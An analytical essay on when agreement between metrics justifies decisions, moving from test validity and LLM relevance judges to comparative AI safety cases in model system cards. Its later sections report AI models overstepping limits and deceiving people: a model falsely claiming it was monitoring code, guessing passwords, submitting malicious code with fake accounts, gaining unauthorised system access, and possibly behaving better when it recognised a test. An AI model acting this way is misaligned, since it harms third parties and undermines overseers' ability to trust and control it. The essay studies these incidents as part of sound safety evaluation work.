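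Dorans adds in a footnote that among students who scored 750 or more in SAT mathematics, no other test would be much use for predicting the score, not even another edition of the SAT. Two editions of one test agree as closely as two tests can, but only 2.3% of the sample scored that high, so this is an extreme case of restriction of range. Harder questions would help separate these students, because a question gives the most information about people who have an even chance of answering it correctly.

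### Equal totals and unequal treatment

Tests can also agree about people in general and disagree about a particular group. Suppose a reading test has 20 questions on passages about the sea and 20 on passages about farming. Two children read equally well, but one lives on the coast and has an 80% chance of answering each sea question correctly and a 60% chance on each farming question. The other lives inland and has a 60% chance on the sea questions and 80% on the farming ones. Both can expect to score 28. On a test with 30 sea questions and 10 farming questions, the coastal child can expect 30 and the inland child 26.

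Psychometricians say a question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The usual check compares people from each group who have the same total score. That works when the bias affects only some questions. If every question is harder for one group by the same amount, the totals are biased too, and the comparison will not reveal the bias.

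Mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the older SAT total. Moses reports that, largely because of this difference, the concordance between the totals differs for men and women and across racial and ethnic groups. One conversion table for everybody therefore favours some groups, even though the totals correlate at 0.92. Giving tasks different weights may hardly change the ranking of a whole field, as Wainer and Dawes argued, but it may still shift one group's scores consistently in one direction.

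In machine learning, the nearest counterpart is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on whichever group of cases it handles worst. Suppose 95% of a set of bird photographs show the bird against its usual background. A classifier that gets 97% of those right and 60% of the others has an overall accuracy of 95.2%. A second classifier that gets 94% and 90% right has a lower overall accuracy, 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy is 90% instead of 60%. Such gaps between groups arise when a model learns a pattern that holds only in part of the data. Some chest X-ray classifiers, for instance, learned to recognise features of the scanner and then failed at new hospitals.

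The choice of test still matters even when you report the worst group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined benchmarks that rank training methods by worst-group accuracy. In other researchers' published results, the best method on Waterbirds, an image test with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image test. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both tests, so neither was saturated.

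Bell and colleagues then asked whether the two tests measure the same thing. For each benchmark, they trained one model normally and another with more weight on small groups, and compared how well each predicted the worst group's labels. The second model did much better on Waterbirds and worse on NICO++. Misleading patterns therefore make up a large part of the difficulty in Waterbirds, but apparently not in NICO++, so there was little reason to expect the same ranking from both.

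They propose that a valid benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that are hard for the same reason. This uses agreement more carefully than correlating a benchmark with whatever others happen to exist, but two benchmarks with the same flaw would also agree.

### Valid for which use?

The psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane take a position between the two sides. They hold that a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Lane (1999), in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, quotes the 1999 professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores "entailed by proposed uses of tests".

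Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as one judgment with six aspects, including the test's content, the consequences of using it, and its relations with other measures. Agreement between two metrics is evidence about only the last of these. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) recommends writing out the steps that lead from a performance to a decision and checking each one. For a company choosing a search engine, the steps might be that the relevance labels are right, that the average over the test queries will hold for new queries, that higher scores mean more satisfied users, and that the gain is worth the cost of switching. Two metrics that rank search engines alike may be interchangeable at the second step but not at the fourth.

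Some critics object that this definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. A mathematics test can measure mathematics accurately and still be a poor basis for hiring. The distinction is useful, but an evaluator who accepts it has to justify each use separately, so the distinction does not support the claim that the choice between two metrics is harmless in general.

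### Judges that agree on the order and not on the labels

Automatic relevance judges are a clear case where agreement justifies one use but not another. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collects 42 sets of labels that eight teams produced with language models. Each set covers the same 4,423 query-passage pairs from TREC 2023, which people had already labelled from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

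The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of search systems that each set and the human labels produced, and Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on the individual labels. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, and kappa only from 0.06 to 0.29. These are five of the sets:

| Source of the labels | Tau | Kappa | Passages labelled 2 or 3 | Passages labelled 3 |
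|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 1,185 | 377 |
| prophet-setting2 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 668 | 17 |
| TREMA-4prompts | 0.95 | 0.18 | 2,645 | 432 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 1,216 | 0 |
| willia-umbrela1 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 857 | 249 |
| TREMA-nuggets | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1,403 | 359 |

The two judges that best reproduced the human order of the search systems rate 15% and 60% of the passages as at least highly relevant (2 or 3), while the human labels give 27%. They still reproduce the order because a lenient judge is lenient towards every system.

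NISTRetrieval-instruct0 comes close to the human count of passages rated 2 or 3, but it never gives the top label, so it can't show how often a search engine finds an exact answer. Even when the overall level is correct, the individual labels may not be. TREMA-nuggets gives the top label about as often as people do, but mostly to different passages, and its agreement with people about which passages deserve that label is no better than chance.

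Noisy human labels partly explain the low kappas. One team struggled to get above 0.3 on the practice data, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in earlier studies, and suspected that the labels were noisier than usual. But label noise cannot explain why two automatic judges differ so much from each other.

Rahmani and colleagues stress the need for calibration, which means correcting a judge's tendency to score too high or too low. A sample of human labels would often be enough to estimate the level. If people labelled 400 independent, randomly chosen passages and rated 27% of them highly relevant or better, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. An evaluator could use the automatic judge for the order and the human sample for the level.

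### When an order is enough

Defenders can reply that many decisions don't need a level. A company that has already decided to use one of two equally priced models for the same task only has to know which is better. Dawes made the same point about a graduate school with a fixed number of places.

This reply is correct for such decisions, and comparisons also cancel errors that shift both models' scores equally. If a lenient judge adds ten percentage points to both scores, the difference between them is still accurate. Comparing two models on the same questions also removes the luck of getting an easy or a hard set. An evaluator who needs only an order would waste money by insisting on accurate levels.

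But small changes to the company's situation make the order insufficient. Suppose the better model costs $40,000 a year more, the company handles 100,000 requests a year, and each failure costs it $20. The better model is worth the money only if its failure rate is at least 2 percentage points lower. Two metrics may rank the same model first even though one shows a gap of 1 point and the other a gap of 5.

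The company may also have to decide how many staff should check the answers, or whether to use either model at all. A hospital choosing between two systems that draft discharge letters can usually let doctors keep writing them instead. If it would use neither system if both failed ten times as often, it needs to know the failure rates as well as the order.

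## Can a safety case rest on a comparison with an earlier model?

The developer of a powerful AI model has to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, so it can't estimate their rate from a sample, as a hospital can by checking a few hundred discharge letters for a system's mistakes. Engineers in other hazardous industries judge such risks in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

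AI companies seldom argue so formally. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. But they do argue for the safety of new models in the system cards they publish with them, and some of these arguments take a comparative form:

1. The risk from an earlier model is acceptable.
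2. The new model is no more capable than the earlier one of anything dangerous.
3. So the risk from the new model is acceptable too.

The developer uses a ranking of the two models to draw a conclusion about the new model's level of risk. It never estimates how often the new model will cause harm, because it takes the level of risk from the first premise and uses the second to apply that level to the new model.

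Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used this form of argument for some time. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes an early example in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two models to be very low and extended that judgment to future models within a specified scope. METR (2026) reviewed a later report in which Anthropic's conclusion about automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model".

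### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) compares the model mainly with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released for general access. The comparison matters most for novel chemical and biological weapons. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. For known weapons, Anthropic relies on safeguards instead, assuming that the model may provide significant help.

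Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and with uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. It concluded that Mythos Preview gave limited help to anyone who could not already develop such weapons. It repeats that conclusion for Opus 4.8 because the new model is no more capable in this area. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8. These are some of the results, with higher scores better:

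| Automated test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| First long virology task, end to end | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task, end to end | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Best RNA sequence designed | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Ranking RNA sequences by function (rho), all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Ranking RNA sequences by function (rho), top 5% | −0.029 | 0.214 |

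Opus 4.8 was better than the earlier model at ranking the whole set of RNA sequences. Anthropic replied that a designer would make only the most promising sequences, so it added the correlation within the top 5%, where Opus 4.8 did no better than chance. This is a sensible argument, and the critics make the same one about the top of a ranking. But Anthropic added the metric after Opus 4.8 had scored higher on the original one, and with enough metrics to choose from, a developer can usually find one that gives the order it expected. Anthropic reported the same metric for its next model, which gives some protection against choosing a metric for its result.

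Opus 4.8 also scored higher than Mythos Preview on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, succeeding for seven of ten pathogens while Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's zero mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach, and it does not rely on this test for its decisions.

Anthropic assesses AI research ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between its predecessor Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3), so Anthropic extended to Opus 4.8 its finding that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic also gives direct evidence from about 5,600 sessions in which staff used Opus 4.8. In one session, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running.

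Anthropic's assessment of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 combines several comparisons. The model was less capable than Mythos Preview, no better than Opus 4.7 at acting covertly, and better behaved than Opus 4.7 on most measures. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not significantly increase the overall risk.

### Claude Opus 5

The comparison was harder to make two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's chemical and biological risk no higher than that of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. On the virology questions, for example, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

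Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger than Opus 5 because of how the two models handled long, open-ended work. In a small experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one, it dropped the requirement to avoid binding the second protein and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing. Both times it got stuck checking its own work, a problem Anthropic had also seen elsewhere.

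The task is closer to real weapons research than a set of virology questions is, so it deserves some weight. But three runs are very few. If both models had the same probability p of finishing, the chance of one success by Mythos 5 and two failures by Opus 5 would be p(1 − p)², which can be as high as 15%. A skilled user might also notice the endless checking and tell the model to stop.

For AI research, Anthropic relied less on the comparison. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, the highest result so far but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic's main evidence was that staff had used Opus 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress and found none. For misaligned behaviour, the main baseline was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic still considered its most capable general-access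 model.

### OpenAI's open model

OpenAI used a comparison with an earlier model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Because users can strip the safeguards from such a model, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did so themselves before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how they trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. They also compared it with other downloadable models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

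These comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI can use them to answer the objection that a model may score low because nobody has tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. This objection is harder for Anthropic to answer.

### What the comparison has in its favour

Defenders of the comparative form can say that it is stronger than a rank correlation. A correlation across many models allows exceptions, and the new model could be one of them. If the new model is weaker than the earlier one at every step a dangerous task requires, we don't need to know how well any two metrics agree across models. The argument then resembles dominance between systems, in which one is at least as good as the other on every case.

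The earlier model has also been in use, so thousands of people may have tried to misuse it in ways that no tester thought of, and the developer has had time to find its weaknesses. A new model has no such history, but by comparing the two, the developer can use the earlier model's history as evidence about the new one.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one also saves experts' time. A laboratory that ran a full set of uplift trials on every minor release would have fewer experts available for a model that advances the frontier. American regulators accept a similar trade-off for many medical devices, which they clear if the makers show that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

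Sometimes the difference between two models is too large to be luck, and too large for the choice of metric to matter much. When Anthropic asked its models to exploit flaws in Firefox without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of 250 trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. Mythos Preview also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, another hacking test.

### Does the comparison cover the dangerous ability?

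In both cards, Anthropic says it skipped the tests with human participants because the new model is behind the frontier. But those tests would also be among the best ways to find out whether it is. If a new model had an ability that the automated tests missed, they would place it below the baseline, and nobody would run the tests with human participants that could correct the mistake.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem in the Opus 5 card. It says automated tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive, and uses this to explain why Mythos 5 could be stronger despite similar scores. The same doubt applies to the Opus 4.8 comparison, which relied mainly on lower scores on automated tests.

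Saturated tests cause a related problem. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored a perfect 1.00 on one part of a virology task, so that part was too easy to show whether their abilities differ. Opus 5 passed the highest human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic stopped using the suite as evidence that a model is below the danger threshold.

Two models can also tie because the test is too imprecise to detect a difference between them. The 95% interval on the benchmark index runs from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview was only 2.8 points, and the index could easily have missed a lead of that size for Opus 5. To show that a new model is no more capable, a developer has to rule out a difference large enough to matter, not just fail to find one.

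### Lower ability and higher risk

Even a correct comparison of two models' abilities does not show which is riskier, because the harm also depends on how many people use each model and on what its safeguards stop. A new model that is half as capable of the dangerous task as an earlier one could still pose more risk if the new model is open to everyone and the earlier one only to a limited group.

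| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts per year | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the model's help is then enough | 2% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 5 |

The less capable model causes 25 times as much harm. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic made the same change in access when it released Opus 4.8 to the public after Mythos Preview.

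In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic adds two risks that arise from wider release: the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Anthropic calls its ability to monitor such use a weak protection. It also changes the baseline to Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. But Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic can't use the comparison in its original form. It has to argue that the increase in ability is too small to raise the risk significantly, which is a judgment about a level rather than a ranking.

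Safeguards can reverse the ranking of two models. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 73.1%. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 1.0% and Opus 4.7 on 7.1%, so the more capable model was less useful to an attacker.

The reverse can happen when a developer loosens a safeguard. Opus 5 has the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, except that all users may ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic made this change to help customers secure their own programs. It still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more. The exception may well be worthwhile, but its risk depends on how people use it, and comparing scores on hacking tests cannot show that.

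### Better behaviour and more serious failures

Comparing how well two models behave can be more misleading than comparing their abilities. In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic reported that the model behaved better on average than its predecessors, but that its rare failures were more serious. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire experienced guides for harder climbs. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic still calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, and rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than it was before Mythos Preview.

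Anyone who ranked the models' risks by average alignment score would have concluded that Mythos Preview was safer than earlier models. The scores may have been accurate, but they mostly measured ordinary misbehaviour. That had become less common, while a single failure could now do more damage.

The oil company BP made a similar mistake. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 others. In 2007, an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported that BP, across its five American refineries, had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. But an injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, which have different causes from explosions. A refinery can lower its injury rate by making workers wear better boots and hold the handrails,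 even while its pressure-relief equipment decays.

The panel recommended that BP track indicators tied to major accidents, including early warnings, in addition to counting minor failures. It is therefore useful to ask whether a minor failure could have the same cause as a serious one. Some minor failures in language models probably do. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic saw no significant risk in occasional behaviour of this kind, but days later, a similar willingness to ignore a barrier led to a much worse failure by Mythos 5.

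### When the baseline is worse than it looked

On July 25, the day after Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, Mythos 5 began to misbehave in a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model mistook an unrelated developer's software for part of the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

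In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than one in 10,000 of the completions it checked, about as often as Mythos 5 did. That figure is a share of single completions in staff use, whereas the other is a share of long hacking runs with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. Still, the contrast shows that a low rate in ordinary work is weak evidence about behaviour under pressure. A rate similar to that of Mythos 5 is also less reassuring after the incident than it was before.

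Newer models showed much less of this behaviour when Anthropic and AISI tested them. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved cautiously because they recognised the test. If they did, a comparison between an old model and a new one may partly measure how well each can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

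Even after a model has been in use for some time, its developer may not know about all its failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a test in January. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases in the summer, but the search missed the set that contained this one, and Anthropic did not find the incident until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which is much better evidence than the first search.

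In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" because Opus 5 did not raise it above the level already assessed for earlier models. Three weeks later it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models it had by July 15, including Mythos 5. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, the rating for misaligned behaviour rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low". Even so, the Opus 5 card could have been right that the model did not raise the risk, but already out of date in calling that risk "very low".

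The same blogger notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had described its protections as equal to or stronger than its historical ones. That comparison supports a safety case only to the extent that the historical protections actually worked.

Outside reviewers have found the conclusion of the baseline assessment more convincing than the assessment itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and is not confident that Anthropic's methods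 would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, limited ability is what keeps the risk low, so comparing abilities is more useful than comparing alignment scores. It also means the reassurance is temporary, because a judgment that depended on the old model's limits does not apply to a more capable model, even one that is equally well aligned.

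The baseline for AI research is also in doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Opus 5 card had placed Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 and put both below the threshold on the same two grounds. Anthropic reworded the threshold between the two judgments, so they may not concern exactly the same one. But a model that matches a baseline near the threshold could be on either side of it.

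Small errors can also accumulate over a chain of comparisons. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 does not "significantly" increase the risk. If ten successive models each added 10% to the risk, each increase might seem insignificant, but the tenth model would be 2.6 times as risky as the original model. In medicine, for example, the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip implant in 2010 that American regulators had cleared as equivalent to earlier devices. About one in eight of the implants had needed replacing within five years.

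### Why nobody can simply measure the level

A developer could avoid all of these difficulties by measuring the new model's failure rate directly. For rare failures, this is close to impossible. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives:

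p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that a model fails less than once in a million trials, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The trials also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to cause the failure. Methods for estimating rare outputs can reduce the number of trials, but they require a way to recognise the failure in a single answer, and a catastrophe may take weeks of work by a model and a person together.

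Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish such a rate for software.

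They also considered running several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. If three versions each failed independently once in a thousand hours, all three would fail together once in a billion hours. But independence is an assumption, and checking it would require observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards makes the same assumption, but an attacker who defeats one safeguard may have found a method that defeats the others.

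Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run without failure for some period should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. With a uniform prior over p, for example, the probability that n failure-free trials will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. To be confident of a billion failure-free hours, an engineer needs either about that many hours of experience or very strong grounds for confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini found that good engineering practice and experience with similar products could not supply grounds that strong.

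Comparing two models' rates of a rare failure takes even more data than measuring one model's rate. Suppose both models fail once in a million trials, and a developer wants an 80% chance of ruling out, at 95% confidence, that the new model fails twice as often as the earlier one. The developer would need about 26 failures from each model, or about 26 million trials of each. A comparative safety case therefore has to compare something that occurs often enough to measure, such as success on the steps of a dangerous task, and then argue that this determines the risk of the rare event.

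The earlier model's record can include many more trials than any test. If people had used it 300 million times without a catastrophe, the same formula would limit the rate to about one in 100 million uses. But the record counts only if someone would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches a share d of incidents, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so catching only one incident in ten makes the limit ten times higher. The value of d is close to 1 for an immediate disaster, but it could be far lower for a slow one, such as subtle sabotage of safety research, and nobody knows how low.

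### The evidence that would make the comparison sound

The developer should start with a baseline model whose risk an outside body has assessed with full access, for a stated use and with stated safeguards. It should also measure how much the monitoring misses, for example by planting known incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the system finds. It should compare later models with that baseline, because comparing each one with the most recent release lets small increases in risk add up. If new evidence raises the baseline's risk rating, the developer should reopen every judgment that depends on the baseline.

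The tests should then cover each ability that the dangerous task needs and be hard enough that neither model scores close to perfect. Before running them, the developer should set the metrics and the largest difference it would accept, as researchers do in drug trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. Testers should put equal effort into drawing out both models' abilities, including by training them for the task, as OpenAI did. They should also run the expensive human trials on some models that the cheap tests place behind the frontier. If the human trials kept confirming that order, skipping them for other models would be much easier to defend.

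The risk added by wider access and looser safeguards needs a separate argument, because tests of a model's ability cannot measure it. A system card may be the wrong place for that argument, since the total risk depends on everything a company runs at once, including unreleased models. METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of single models at release.

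By these standards, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview is well supported as a claim about ability. There is not yet enough evidence that Opus 5 is less useful than Mythos 5 for developing novel weapons. Supporting that claim would take many more than three protein-design runs, using the final version of Opus 5 and letting a person intervene when the model got stuck, as well as the red-teaming and uplift trials that Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview.
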